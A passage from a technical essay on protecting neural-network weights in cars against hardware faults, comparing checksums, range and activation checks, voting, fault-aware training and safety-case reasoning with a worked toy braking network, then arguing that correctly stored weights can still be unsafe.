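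Other designs need less extra memory. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (Huang, Siegel and Jiang, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to choose the bits that matter most to the network's performance, and protects only those. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019) trains 8-bit networks so that seven of every eight weights stay small. Each small weight has one bit that only repeats the sign. Storing the check bits there gives the same protection as ordinary SECDED with no extra memory. *SANAI* (2026) also stores its check bits inside the weights, but finds that 4-bit weights have too little room for them.

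### Checksums and range checks on the stored weights

A checksum is a short number calculated from a whole file. The developers calculate it when they release the weights, and the car later recalculates it and compares the two. The simplest kind is the sum of the stored integers. The eight weights of the braking network are 50, 25, −50, 75, 80, 60, −20 and 90, which add up to 310. When 80 becomes −48, the sum falls to 182 and no longer matches the original checksum.

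A range check instead tests whether each weight lies between a lower and an upper limit. In the earlier campaign on this network, six bit flips changed the decision on at least one of the three inputs. The table shows which of them each check would catch. The limits are the smallest and largest healthy weights, first in the whole network (−0.5 to 0.9) and then in the layer containing the flipped bit.

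| Weight | Becomes | Limits for the whole network | Limits for each layer | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.78 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 0.25 | −1.03 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 0.8 | −0.48 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 0.6 | −0.68 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| −0.2 | 1.08 | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The network-wide check accepts −0.48 because the network already contains a weight of −0.5. Separate limits for each layer catch it only because the output layer has four weights, none below −0.2. A real layer may have thousands of weights on both sides of zero, and −0.48 could easily fall within their range. The checksum does not depend on how plausible a value is.

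Simple sums can also miss errors. An eight-bit checksum wraps around at 256, so flipping the top bits of both 0.8 and 0.6, which lowers the sum by exactly 256, leaves it unchanged. Engineers therefore prefer a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which depends on the position of every bit. A 32-bit CRC misses about one in four billion random corruptions. An attacker could still alter the file so that the CRC matches, and guarding against that takes a cryptographic signature.

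A check that runs only at start-up misses weights corrupted by a particle strike while the car is driving. If the car rechecks its weights every ten seconds and processes 30 images a second, a corrupt weight can affect up to 300 images before a check detects it. More frequent checks shorten this period but use more memory bandwidth.

A matching checksum shows only that the stored file is unchanged. It would also match if training had produced a bad weight, or if someone had installed last year's file together with last year's checksum. Clause 10.3.5 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, covers protecting data and parameters from accidental and deliberate damage. It calls for risk assessment and for configuration control throughout the model's life, including records of where the data came from and who may access it, but does not prescribe a particular code. Those records,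 unlike the checksum, would show that the car has the right file.

Neither ECC nor a file checksum detects a processor that reads the right weights and multiplies them wrongly. *ReaLM* (2025) leaves memory faults to ECC and deals only with such computing errors. One defence is algorithm-based fault tolerance, which applies a checksum to the calculation. In the braking network's output layer, the weights on h₁ are 0.8 and −0.2, which add up to 0.6, and those on h₂ add up to 1.5. The two scores must therefore always satisfy

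brake + continue = 0.6h₁ + 1.5h₂

At x = (1, 2) both sides are 2.1. If 0.8 has become −0.48, the scores add up to 0.82 and the check fails. At x = (−1, 2), h₁ is 0, so the fault doesn't change the scores and the check passes. In floating point the two sides differ slightly even without a fault, so engineers must allow a tolerance, and the check misses errors smaller than that.

*Repair Brain Damage* (2026) extends such codes to correct errors in both the weights and the calculation. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes ATTNChecker, which applies checksums to attention, the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to one another.

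### Limits on activations

A wrong weight of 10³⁸ usually produces enormous activations, so engineers can also detect the fault by checking activations. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler and colleagues tested this method, called activation range supervision. They ran three image classifiers on about 143,000 training images and recorded the smallest and largest activation at various points in each network. The maximum was between 1 and 45 in ResNet-50, depending on the layer, and up to 360 in VGG-16. They then added checks that compare every activation with these limits while the network runs.

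The detection experiment flipped one random bit in a 32-bit weight for each image, using 1,000 ImageNet images from 20 classes. It made 10,000 fault injections and was repeated ten times.

| Network | Faults that silently changed a correct answer | Share of these detected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 99.7% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| AlexNet | 2.2% | 98.9% |

At least 99.5% of the harmful faults were flips of the top exponent bit, which explains the high detection rates.

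Geissler and colleagues also tried to repair the damage without stopping the network. In this experiment they flipped only sign and exponent bits. With ten weight faults at once, the unprotected networks misclassified at least half of the images they normally got right. Setting every out-of-range activation to zero reduced this to about 1% or less. Capping these activations at the upper limit worked much less well in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A capped activation is still as large as any the layer produced in fault-free runs on 143,000 images, so it can cause errors in later layers.

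They then retrained ResNet-50 on MIOVision, a set of traffic-camera images, and counted an error as critical if the network mistook a road user for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for a car. Fewer than 41% of the errors from weight faults were critical. Mistaking pedestrians for cars was the most common kind, and zeroing the out-of-range activations prevented over 99% of these errors.

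All these results are for 32-bit numbers with eight exponent bits. In the 8-bit braking network at x = (1, 2), the weight of −0.48 leaves both hidden neurons at their usual output of 1 and lowers the brake score to 0.12. The healthy network can also produce 0.12 on other inputs, so no limit on activations would reveal the fault.

False alarms are another concern. The networks exceeded no limits in the fault-free test of 1,000 images, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a car that processes 30 images a second for 400 hours a year would have about 130,000 false alarms a year among 43 million images. Zeroing a healthy activation will often do no harm, but an emergency stop on every alarm would be unacceptable.

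### Faults that leave no visible trace

In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) present a detector that adds a second stage for faults that don't produce extreme numbers. They tested the detector on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They injected 4,160 permanent faults, each a wrong bit in a random 32-bit weight. They set the detector's thresholds on 8,000 images, tested it on another 2,000, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

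The first stage adds up the outputs of each convolutional layer and raises an alarm if the sum is more than six standard deviations above its normal average. The second checks the decision margin, because a fault that leaves these sums looking normal can usually change the answer only if the margin was already small. When the margin is below a threshold, the system runs a few stored test images with known correct outputs. If any output differs, the system rejects the current answer.

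| Test images | Wrong answers caught | Dangerous faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (first stage only) | 98.53% | 17.22% |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% |

The two columns differ so much because a few faults cause most of the wrong answers. On average, 645 of the faults changed the answer for at least one of the 2,000 images. The first stage caught about 111 of these, which caused nearly all the wrong answers. Each of the others changed the answer for only a few images. The detailed results show that the faults that leave no visible trace cause 1.4% of the wrong answers but make up more than four-fifths of all critical faults. The paper's summary incorrectly gives 1.4% as their share of critical faults.

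For a weight that stays corrupt, the last column is closer to what safety engineers mean by diagnostic coverage. By ISO's grades, 99.67% would be high and 92.5% only medium.

The second stage also adds a lot of computation. Even when there is no fault, about 5.5% of images have a small enough margin to trigger it. This increases total computation by about 28% with five test images and more than doubles it with 21. Since a permanent fault stays in place, a system could instead run the test images at fixed intervals, but there would be a delay before it notices the fault.

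### Triplicated weights with voting

Another option is to store three copies of a weight and use the value that at least two of them share. If one copy of 80 turns into −48, the vote still gives 80. When each bit flips independently with a small probability p, the vote on a bit fails with probability about 3p², or 3 in 10¹² for p = 10⁻⁶. Voting fails if two copies have the same fault, for example because they share a defective memory line, or if the voting circuit breaks. Clause 10.2.4 of TR 5469 mentions a variant that needs less hardware, in which one processor repeats the calculation three times and votes on the results. This helps against a temporary disturbance in the processor but not against a corrupt weight, because all three runs read the same weight.

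Storing three copies of every weight adds 200% to the memory. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, triplicated only the most important 1% of weights. They found these weights with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output, dividing the credit for a result among the weights that contributed to it. They tested AlexNet on MNIST and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with bit flips in 32-bit weights.

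With this selection, AlexNet lost at most 2% of its accuracy. When they instead triplicated the 1% of weights with the largest magnitudes, accuracy fell below 30%. They report an extra memory cost of 1%, compared with 16% to 21% for selection by magnitude at the same level of protection. (Two additional copies of 1% of the weights should really add about 2%.)

These results are less impressive in light of the published algorithm, which injects faults only into the weights selected for triplication. A good result therefore shows that voting works on those weights, but not that the other 99% can do without it. The algorithm also flips the second-highest exponent bit, which is already 1 in a typical weight below 1, so the flip reduces the weight almost to zero. The test leaves out flips of the top exponent bit, which caused nearly all the harm in the range supervision tests. A fairer test would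 inject faults into every bit of every weight, including the extra copies.

### Training with simulated faults

Developers can also prepare a network for faults during training. Clause 10.3.2 of TR 5469 recommends fault-aware training when disturbances are predictable, as with hardware errors, and says it makes networks more resilient to specific fault models. The training program flips random bits while the network learns, so training favours weights that still work when some bits are wrong.

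Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, tested fault-aware training on a small classifier for MNIST digits and on MobileNetV2 with CIFAR-10. Both networks used 8-bit weights and activations, and the random bit flips could hit either. With a 1% loss of accuracy allowed, the small network tolerated over 50% more faults than it did without this training, and MobileNetV2 tolerated three times as many. The training did not reduce either network's accuracy when there were no faults.

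The method needs no extra hardware for the parts it covers and no extra time in service, but it doesn't cover the biases and running sums, which were the most sensitive parts. These used 32-bit integers, in which one flipped bit can cause a huge error. Such errors made training unstable, so Vinck and colleagues had to assume that hardware protected those parts. The trained network also doesn't report faults, so corrupt weights can stay in place and accumulate. Because the benefit is an average over random faults, the network could still contain a single weight whose top bit determines whether the car brakes.

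### Bounded weight transformations

With 32-bit weights, a simple way to rule out enormous values is to pass each stored weight through a function with a limited output. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, use functions such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. The network learns with the function in place. In service, the memory holds the value v, and the processor uses

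w = tanh(v)

The memory stores a weight of 0.6 as 0.693, and the processor applies tanh to recover the weight. If the top exponent bit flips, the stored value becomes 2.4 × 10³⁸, which tanh converts to a weight of 1. The memory stores a weight of 0.8 as 1.099, and the same flip turns this into "not a number", which tanh cannot repair but a simple check can detect.

They tested ResNet-18 on ImageNet, giving each weight bit a 1 in 100,000 chance of flipping. In the 32-bit version, this flips several thousand bits at once.

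| Format | Function | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | None | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| 32-bit floating point | tanh | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| 8-bit fixed point | None | 66.9% | 48.0% |
| 8-bit fixed point | tanh | 67.1% | 62.6% |

Five rounds of further training were enough to adapt an existing network. At ten times the fault rate, the protected network lost more than half its accuracy. The processor also has to apply the function whenever it loads the weights.

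This method limits how large a wrong weight can be, but it doesn't detect or correct the fault. In an 8-bit version of the braking network with tanh, the weight 0.8 would be stored as 1.10, and a flip of the top bit would change the stored value to −0.18. After applying tanh, the processor would use a weight of about −0.18, and the car would still fail to brake at x = (1, 2).

*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) proposes a related method that multiplies each layer's weights by a constant before storage and divides them by it when they are read back. In a fixed-point format, the division also reduces the error from a bit flip by the same factor, provided the enlarged weights still fit within the format's range.

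### From a fault rate to a residual rate

A safety engineer needs to know how often a dangerous fault gets past the safeguards. Let λ be the rate of weight faults, h the fraction that is harmful, d the fraction of harmful faults that the system detects, and r the chance that its response to a detected fault works. Then

residual rate = λ × h × [(1 − d) + d(1 − r)]

The first term in the brackets covers undetected faults, and the second covers detected faults that the system handles badly. Geissler and colleagues use a similar formula without the d in the second term. Omitting it makes little difference when detection is nearly perfect, but would give twice the true rate with no detection and no working response.

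The numbers in this example are illustrative. The car has 32-bit weights and a detector like the one from Turin, with 21 test images.

| Step | Illustrative value | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight faults, λ | 100 FIT | One memory part without ECC holds all the weights; every fault is one wrong bit | 100 FIT |
| Harmful fraction, h | 15.5% | The car's network behaves like ResNet-20, where 645 of 4,160 faults changed an answer | 15.5 FIT harmful |
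| Detected fraction, d | 92.5% | The detector works as well on the road as on CIFAR-10 | 14.3 FIT detected, 1.2 FIT missed |
| Successful response, r | 99% | The car reloads the weights or stops safely; a guess, with no measurement behind it | 0.14 FIT handled badly |
| Residual rate | | | About 1.3 FIT |

A million cars driving 400 hours a year each would have about six harmful faults a year without the detector. With it, there would be about one every two years that the detector missed or the car handled badly. For the most stringent level, ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of 10 FIT for all the random hardware faults that could defeat the safety goal. This memory part alone would use 13% of that.

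In the Turin test, a random fault caused a wrong answer on a random image about 2.2% of the time, and the detector caught 99.67% of those wrong answers. Counting missed wrong answers instead of missed faults therefore gives 100 FIT × 0.022 × 0.0033 = 0.007 FIT, over 150 times lower than the 1.2 FIT for missed faults. But the weight in this example stays corrupt for the whole drive, so the rate per fault is the right one to use. That rate may be too pessimistic, since one wrong image rarely causes an accident. Fault injection in a driving simulator could measure how much it overstates the risk.

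Adding ECC changes h and d as well as λ. If ECC corrects 99 of the 100 FIT, the remaining 1 FIT consists of faults with several wrong bits, so the values of h and d measured with single wrong bits no longer apply. A cautious engineer can assume that every remaining fault is harmful and goes undetected. The residual rate is then 1 FIT, which is still below the 1.3 FIT for the detector without ECC. If a standard part with ECC is available, it is usually the better first choice, and activation limits or test images can then guard against the faults it does not correct.

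### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* presents one for range supervision. Its main claim, that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors, rests on three others: the system detects critical soft errors, it mitigates them, and the errors that remain are no more severe than before. The detection rates support the first of these, the repair experiments support the second, and the traffic-camera results support the third.

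The argument also includes a list of assumptions. The injected faults must represent real ones, the rate of soft errors must be known, and the images used to set the limits must suit the task. The weights must be in a format with eight exponent bits, and a fallback must be available when the network produces infinity or "not a number". If a developer converts the network to 8-bit integers, the detection evidence no longer applies, even if accuracy is unchanged.

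Geissler and colleagues counted a fault as harmful only if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Before injecting faults in the traffic-camera test, they removed every image that the fault-free network misclassified, so their results exclude pedestrians whom the network misses even with intact weights.

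## Why correctly stored weights can still be unsafe

Geissler and colleagues left out the images that their networks misclassified with intact weights. Such errors matter for safety because the weights determine what a network does, and a network can still be unsafe when none of them is faulty. The braking network is small enough to test this by hand.

At x = (−1, 4), the gap to the object ahead is growing, but the object looks very large. With every weight exactly as trained, h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 3.5, so

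brake = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.5

continue = −0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.05

and the car continues. Suppose a lorry has just cut in two metres ahead and is slowly pulling away. A careful driver would brake to restore a safe distance, so the network's decision is wrong. The checksum matches, the error-correcting memory has nothing to correct, and every weight passes its range check.

The same failure occurs on other inputs, because the trained network almost ignores how large the object looks. When both hidden neurons are on, the score for braking exceeds the score for not braking by 0.65x₁ + 0.025x₂, so with x₁ at −1 the car brakes only if x₂ is above 26.

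A shortcoming of this kind, in a model that the hardware stores and runs correctly, is called an insufficiency. Car makers deal with insufficiencies under "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers unsafe behaviour without any malfunction (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*). The safety framework for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives itself under limited conditions, addressed performance limitations and insufficient specifications as well as hardware and software faults (Werling, Faller et al., 2025, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) warns that such hazards can also come from components that developers do not normally class as safety-relevant.

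### Injecting faults into a network that is already wrong

An engineer could test all 64 bit flips on the 8-bit network at (−1, 4), where the reference output is "continue". Nine flips change the output to "brake", so the engineer records nine harmful faults and 55 masked ones. If the car should brake, these labels are backwards, because the "harmful" faults make it brake and the "masked" ones leave it driving on.

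Two of the nine even improve the network, as far as five inputs can show. One flip turns the weight 0.9 into 0.74, and another turns 0.75 into 0.11. With either fault, the car brakes at (−1, 4) and still decides correctly at the four inputs from earlier: it brakes at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 3) and continues at (−1, 2). Error-correcting memory would restore the trained weight and, with it, the failure. (It should, of course. Nobody wants a car that depends on lucky particle strikes.)

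### The same function with different weights

Perhaps a more careful analyst could look at the weights themselves and see that one of them is too high. The trouble is that a weight's size has no functional meaning by itself, as the ReLU neuron with doubled weights showed. In the braking network, multiply the two weights into h₁ by 10 and divide the two weights out of it by 10:

| Connection | Original | Rescaled |
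|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 0.5 | 5 |
| x₂ to h₁ | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| h₁ to brake | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| h₁ to continue | −0.2 | −0.02 |

Half the weights in the network have changed, but both scores stay the same for every possible input. At (1, 2), for example, h₁ is now 10 and the brake score is 0.08 × 10 + 0.6 = 1.4, as before. The car still fails to brake at (−1, 4).

If only the third weight had changed, from 0.8 to 0.08, the brake score at (1, 2) would be 0.68, below the score of 0.7 for continuing, and the car would keep driving. The same value of 0.08 would be safe if the incoming weights were 5 and 2.5 instead of 0.5 and 0.25.

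This works because ReLU(λz) = λ × ReLU(z) for any positive λ. For a neuron with incoming weight v, bias c and outgoing weight u,

(u/λ) × ReLU(λvx + λc) = u × ReLU(vx + c)

The bias has to grow with the incoming weights, or the neuron would switch on at a different input. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) includes a short proof for fully connected networks. The rule for rescaling all the neurons of a deep network at once appears in *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). Each neuron j gets its own positive factor λⱼ, and the inputs and outputs of the network keep a factor of 1. Then

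new wᵢⱼ = (λⱼ / λᵢ) × wᵢⱼ

new bⱼ = λⱼ × bⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j. By choosing the factors, anyone can give a particular non-zero weight on a hidden neuron whatever magnitude they like, though not a different sign.

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) states a version of the rule for feedforward networks in which each connection has its own weight and there are no normalisation layers. These conditions exclude many real networks, but the weights of other networks can also be changed without affecting the output, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If a network uses tanh in place of ReLU, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron leaves the output the same. In the attention layers of a language model, doubling all the "query" weights and halving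 all the "key" weights has no effect, because only their product matters. In almost any network, two neurons in the same layer can be swapped along with their weights. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) automate the search for such transformations and find some in pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

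The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of how differently the networks behave. Rescaling h₁ moved one weight by 4.5 and had no effect, while lowering the 0.8 weight by 0.72 prevented the car from braking. For this reason, *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) argues that a good bound on the difference between two networks' outputs should not change when someone rescales one of them.

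An analyst might try to give "too high" a meaning in two ways. One is to analyse quantities that rescaling doesn't change. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) use the products of the weights along each path through the network in *Path-conditioned training*. The product for the path from x₁ through h₁ to the brake score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 before rescaling and 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 after. Together with the signs of the weights, these products determine the function. The braking network has eight such paths, which is manageable, but Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number for ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, at around 10⁵³.

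The other way is to adopt a convention, for instance that the squares of the weights into each neuron add up to 1. Each ReLU neuron then has only one permitted scale. This answers the rescaling argument, and I see no objection to it in principle, but the analyst still has to say which of the remaining values is wrong.

### Eight weights to blame

Suppose we call a weight too high or too low if changing it alone would correct the decision at (−1, 4) without making any of the other four decisions wrong. This definition looks more promising because it refers to what the network does. Here is the result for the original network.

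| Connection | Trained weight | Values that are right at all five inputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 0.5 | −0.10 to −0.05 | Too high |
| x₂ to h₁ | 0.25 | 0.39 to 0.55 | Too low |
| x₁ to h₂ | −0.5 | 1.33 to 1.50 | Too low |
| x₂ to h₂ | 0.75 | −0.25 to 0.29 | Too high |
| h₁ to brake | 0.8 | Above 1.9 | Too low |
| h₂ to brake | 0.6 | 0.76 to 0.90 | Too low |
| h₁ to continue | −0.2 | Below −1.3 | Too high |
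| h₂ to continue | 0.9 | 0.60 to 0.74 | Too high |

All eight weights are guilty, and changing any one of them clears the other seven. The wrong decision comes from the combination.

The repairs also make the car behave differently. At (−1, 3), the car brakes if the developers raise the weight 0.6 to 0.85, but continues if they instead raise 0.8 to 2.0. To choose between these repairs, someone has to decide what the car should do at (−1, 3), and they can't determine that by studying the weights.

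This argument rules out identifying a weight as the cause of unsafe behaviour from its value alone. An engineer can still calculate what one fault does while the other weights stay fixed, which is what a campaign measures. Experiments on a particular large network could also trace a behaviour to a small group of weights.

### What working parts prove in other systems

For the pressure vessel, it is reasonable to infer that the system is safe if its parts are sound. A designer first worked out that the vessel does not rupture if the sensor, the controller and the valve all work, then derived each part's specification from that. If every part meets its specification and the vessel still ruptures, the designer must have made a mistake, such as setting the pressure limit too high.

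A weight has no specification of this kind, only a trained value that nobody derived from a safety requirement. Engineers routinely analyse memory cells, which have no safety requirement either and only have to keep their bits. But in a conventional program, somebody can also trace what those bits encode, line by line, back to what the system must do. This trace is missing in a trained network. Clause 9.2.1 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification, so there are no individual statements to trace a behaviour to.

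Clause 9.2.2 describes a related problem in which safeguards interfere with each other. In ordinary software, developers usually design the measures against different risks to work independently, and verify each one separately. In a neural network, adding night-time training images to reduce one risk might also change how the network handles rain, because the same weights serve both. Clause 9.2.3 adds that the structure of conventional software partly matches the structure of the problem, which makes testing by structure efficient. Most systems that learn from data lack this match.

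Salay and Czarnecki tried to quantify the loss. They scored the software verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, giving more weight to the highly recommended ones, and asked how many would still apply.

| Condition | Verification methods still applicable | Testing methods still applicable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
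| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A camera network often has both problems, and the scores don't cover that case. The percentages depend on judgements about which methods apply, so I would not rely on the exact values. The second row still fits the argument here, because an assessor who cannot interpret a network can test it but loses most of the methods that involve examining how it works.

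Salay and colleagues (2017) conclude that developers will find it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment after retraining a network. They point out that training may give a different result even on the same data, and that two results can differ greatly in structure while behaving alike. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer is enough to produce such differences, and 1,000 neurons can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orders.

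That is a good reason not to keep last year's worksheet, but it is a weak argument against analysing weights at all, because the weights in a car stay fixed until the next update and a program can repeat the whole campaign for each release.

### Covering every weight

Structural analysis is appealing partly because it is complete, but it is complete only for the faults in the fault model, and those do not include a weight that training set to an unsuitable value.

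The 8-bit braking network stores its weights in 64 bits, so the weights have 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible settings. An analyst who examined all of them would cover every fault, every combination of faults and every network that training could produce in this format, but would still need to know the right decisions to tell the good settings from the bad ones.

It's also possible that no setting of the weights is good. In the lorry example, the inputs are (−1, 4) and the car should brake. If the car were instead waiting behind a bus that is moving off from a traffic light, the inputs could also be (−1, 4), but the car should continue. The network must give the same answer in both situations because it receives the same two numbers, so each of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ settings is wrong in one of them. This fault is in the choice of inputs, so no list of weights contains it.

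Clause 9.1 of TR 5469 says that a network cannot learn what is not in its training data, and that it probably learns what is there, but not always perfectly.

### Does failure analysis need anything new?

The best-known argument for treating networks like other software comes from Salay and colleagues, who reviewed ISO 26262 in 2017 and identified five areas that machine learning affects: hazards, faults and failure modes, training sets, how much of the system to build with machine learning, and the required techniques.

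They want developers to use special tools to find faults that are specific to machine learning, as opposed to faults that only seem to be. But they argue that the only effect either kind can have is to raise the rate of wrong outputs, and that a trained component can therefore be analyzed for failures in the same way as a programmed one.

They also reviewed the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual software units. About 40% do not apply to machine learning at all, such as the rule against using one variable name for several things. Fault injection applies without changes, and they give the example of breaking a network's links or randomly changing its weights.

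Their conclusion holds at the boundary of the component. An FMEA of the whole car can include the row "detector reports an empty road when a pedestrian is present", along with the effect and the safeguards. The row is equally valid whether the cause is a particle strike or too few training images of people at night. This is useful to an engineer deciding whether to add a radar.

Taken literally, the premise about error rates is false, since two of the 64 bit flips improved the braking network. This exception is minor, because accidental improvements must be rare in a large, well-trained network and nobody would rely on them.

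A more serious problem is that the analysis needs to know which outputs are wrong. The same paper argues that recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify fully, because people grasp such categories partly through examples. Developers can still write partial specifications. Salay and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, the system can reject taller detections. This check catches some false detections, but it can't catch pedestrians the network missed. Someone therefore has to judge the right output for a perception network image by image, whereas an analyst can usually look it up for a programmed component.

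Wrong outputs also differ in how much they matter, as Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link*. Missing a distant vehicle may be harmless, but missing a close one may not be, and the danger usually comes from a sequence of misses rather than a single one. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left, and its detector fails to see an oncoming vehicle, or misjudges its position or speed, for long enough that the car begins its turn. They define "hazardous misperception patterns", each of which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. A pattern might include, for example, the detector missing something within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames.

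Two detectors can each miss 1% of vehicles and still pose different risks, for example if one misses single frames of distant cars and the other loses sight of the same nearby van for two seconds at a time. The 2017 argument relies on the error rate, which is the wrong quantity here. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) records that Salay later developed a version of FMEA specifically for classifiers, which suggests that failure analysis did need something new.

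Salay and Czarnecki raise another difficulty in their 2018 report. ISO 26262 tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failures because nobody can eliminate them. Developers can fix software errors on known inputs, however, so every failed test is serious and needs careful assessment. A trained network nearly always fails some of its tests. These failures are systematic, so they do not belong in the FIT budget with random hardware failures, even when they are expressed as an error rate.

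I think the 2017 claim holds for failure modes, since the rest of the car receives nothing more unusual from a faulty network than a wrong output. It goes too far as a claim about the whole analysis.

### Criteria that start from behaviour

Kurd and Kelly approached the problem from the other end. Their 2003 criteria say almost nothing about stored weights. To be acceptably safe for its task, a network has to meet four goals:

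- it has learned the intended function, or a safe part of it;
- its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns;
- it tolerates faults in its inputs;
- it does not produce hazardous outputs.

The second goal concerns the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the individual weights. The third uses an unusual definition of a fault as an input outside the specified set.

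At (−1, 4), assuming this input belongs to the specified set, there is no fault in their sense and no weight fault. The network still fails the first and last goals, because its output differs from the intended one and is hazardous. A bit flip that stopped the car from braking at (1, 2) would fail the same two goals. The criteria therefore detect both failures, but they don't help locate the memory fault that caused the second.

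Kurd and Kelly want more than tests to show that a network meets the first goal. They suggest looking for architectures in which each parameter has a meaningful mapping to some description of function. Such a mapping would give meaning to calling a parameter "too high". They recognise that typical networks lack this mapping and scatter their behaviour around the weights "in incomprehensible fashion". Rescaling a ReLU network can change a weight from 0.5 to 5 without changing what the network computes, so any description of what that weight does would have to fit both values equally well.

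*Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes a network whose behaviour engineers can express as meaningful rules, with constraints derived from a hazard analysis. An earlier paper, *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005), tests the idea on a simulated engine, where the controller adapts as the engine wears. In a rule such as "when the gap is small, brake hard", one parameter might set the distance below which a gap counts as small. An engineer could then sensibly object that two metres is too low.

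This shows that the problem comes from how ordinary networks are designed, not from numbers in general. But an engine controller works with quantities that already have names, such as speed and temperature. A network that reads camera images has to learn its own features from millions of pixels, and I know of no comparable rulebook for such a network.

### The question weight faults were meant to answer

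Weight fault models still suit their original purpose. They came from the study of hardware faults, where the question is whether a network behaves as it did in testing even after something damages its memory. For that question, the trained value is the right standard of comparison, whether or not it is a good value.

The effect of a hardware fault can depend on the sizes of individual weights, which rescaling changes without changing what the network computes. At (1, 2), the weight from h₁ to the brake score can fall by up to 0.7 in the original network before the car stops braking. In the rescaled network it can fall by only 0.07, because h₁ is ten times larger. Faults that multiply a weight by some factor, such as loss, sign reversal or a 20% drift, have the same effect in both networks, but additive faults and bit flips generally do not.

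Rescaling also changes the number of dangerous bits. The rescaled weights into the hidden layer no longer fit an 8-bit format with a scale factor of 0.01, so suppose the developers use 0.05 for that layer and keep 0.01 for the other. Every weight still has an exact representation. Of the 64 possible bit flips, 5 change the decision at (1, 2) in the original network, compared with 8 in the rescaled one.

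So the two networks are equally safe or unsafe on every input when memory is intact. An engineer who expects particle strikes should still prefer the first, and only an analysis of the stored weights could have shown this.

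## Tracing a wrong behaviour to particular weights

An engineer cannot tell from a weight's value whether it caused an unsafe decision, but could start from the decision and work backwards. Programmers debug this way when they use spectrum-based fault localisation. They run a program on many tests, record which lines ran in each one, and look first at the lines that ran mostly in failing tests. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied this method to neural networks, with neurons in place of lines of code.

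In this literature, the "fault" an engineer looks for is a part of the network that training left in a bad state, even though the memory is intact. Safety engineers would call that an insufficiency.

### Scoring two suspects

The engineer first records each neuron's output on inputs whose correct answers are known. The braking network has five such inputs, and it fails on one.

| Input | Result | h₁ | h₂ |
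|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | Pass | 1.25 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | Pass | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| (−1, 2) | Pass | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 4) | Fail | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Next, the engineer picks a threshold above which a neuron counts as active, and gives each neuron a score. A common one, named Tarantula, is

suspicion = F / (F + P)

where F is the share of failing inputs on which the neuron is active and P is the share of passing inputs on which it is active. With a threshold of 0, both neurons are active on the failing input and on three of the four passing ones, so both score 1 / (1 + 0.75), or 0.57. With a threshold of 1.5, h₁ is never active and scores 0, while h₂ scores 0.67. With a threshold of 3, h₂ scores a perfect 1. The case against h₂ therefore depends on a threshold that the engineer chose. (Rescaling h₁ by ten would raise its score at the 1.5 threshold from 0 to 0.57 without changing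 any output.)

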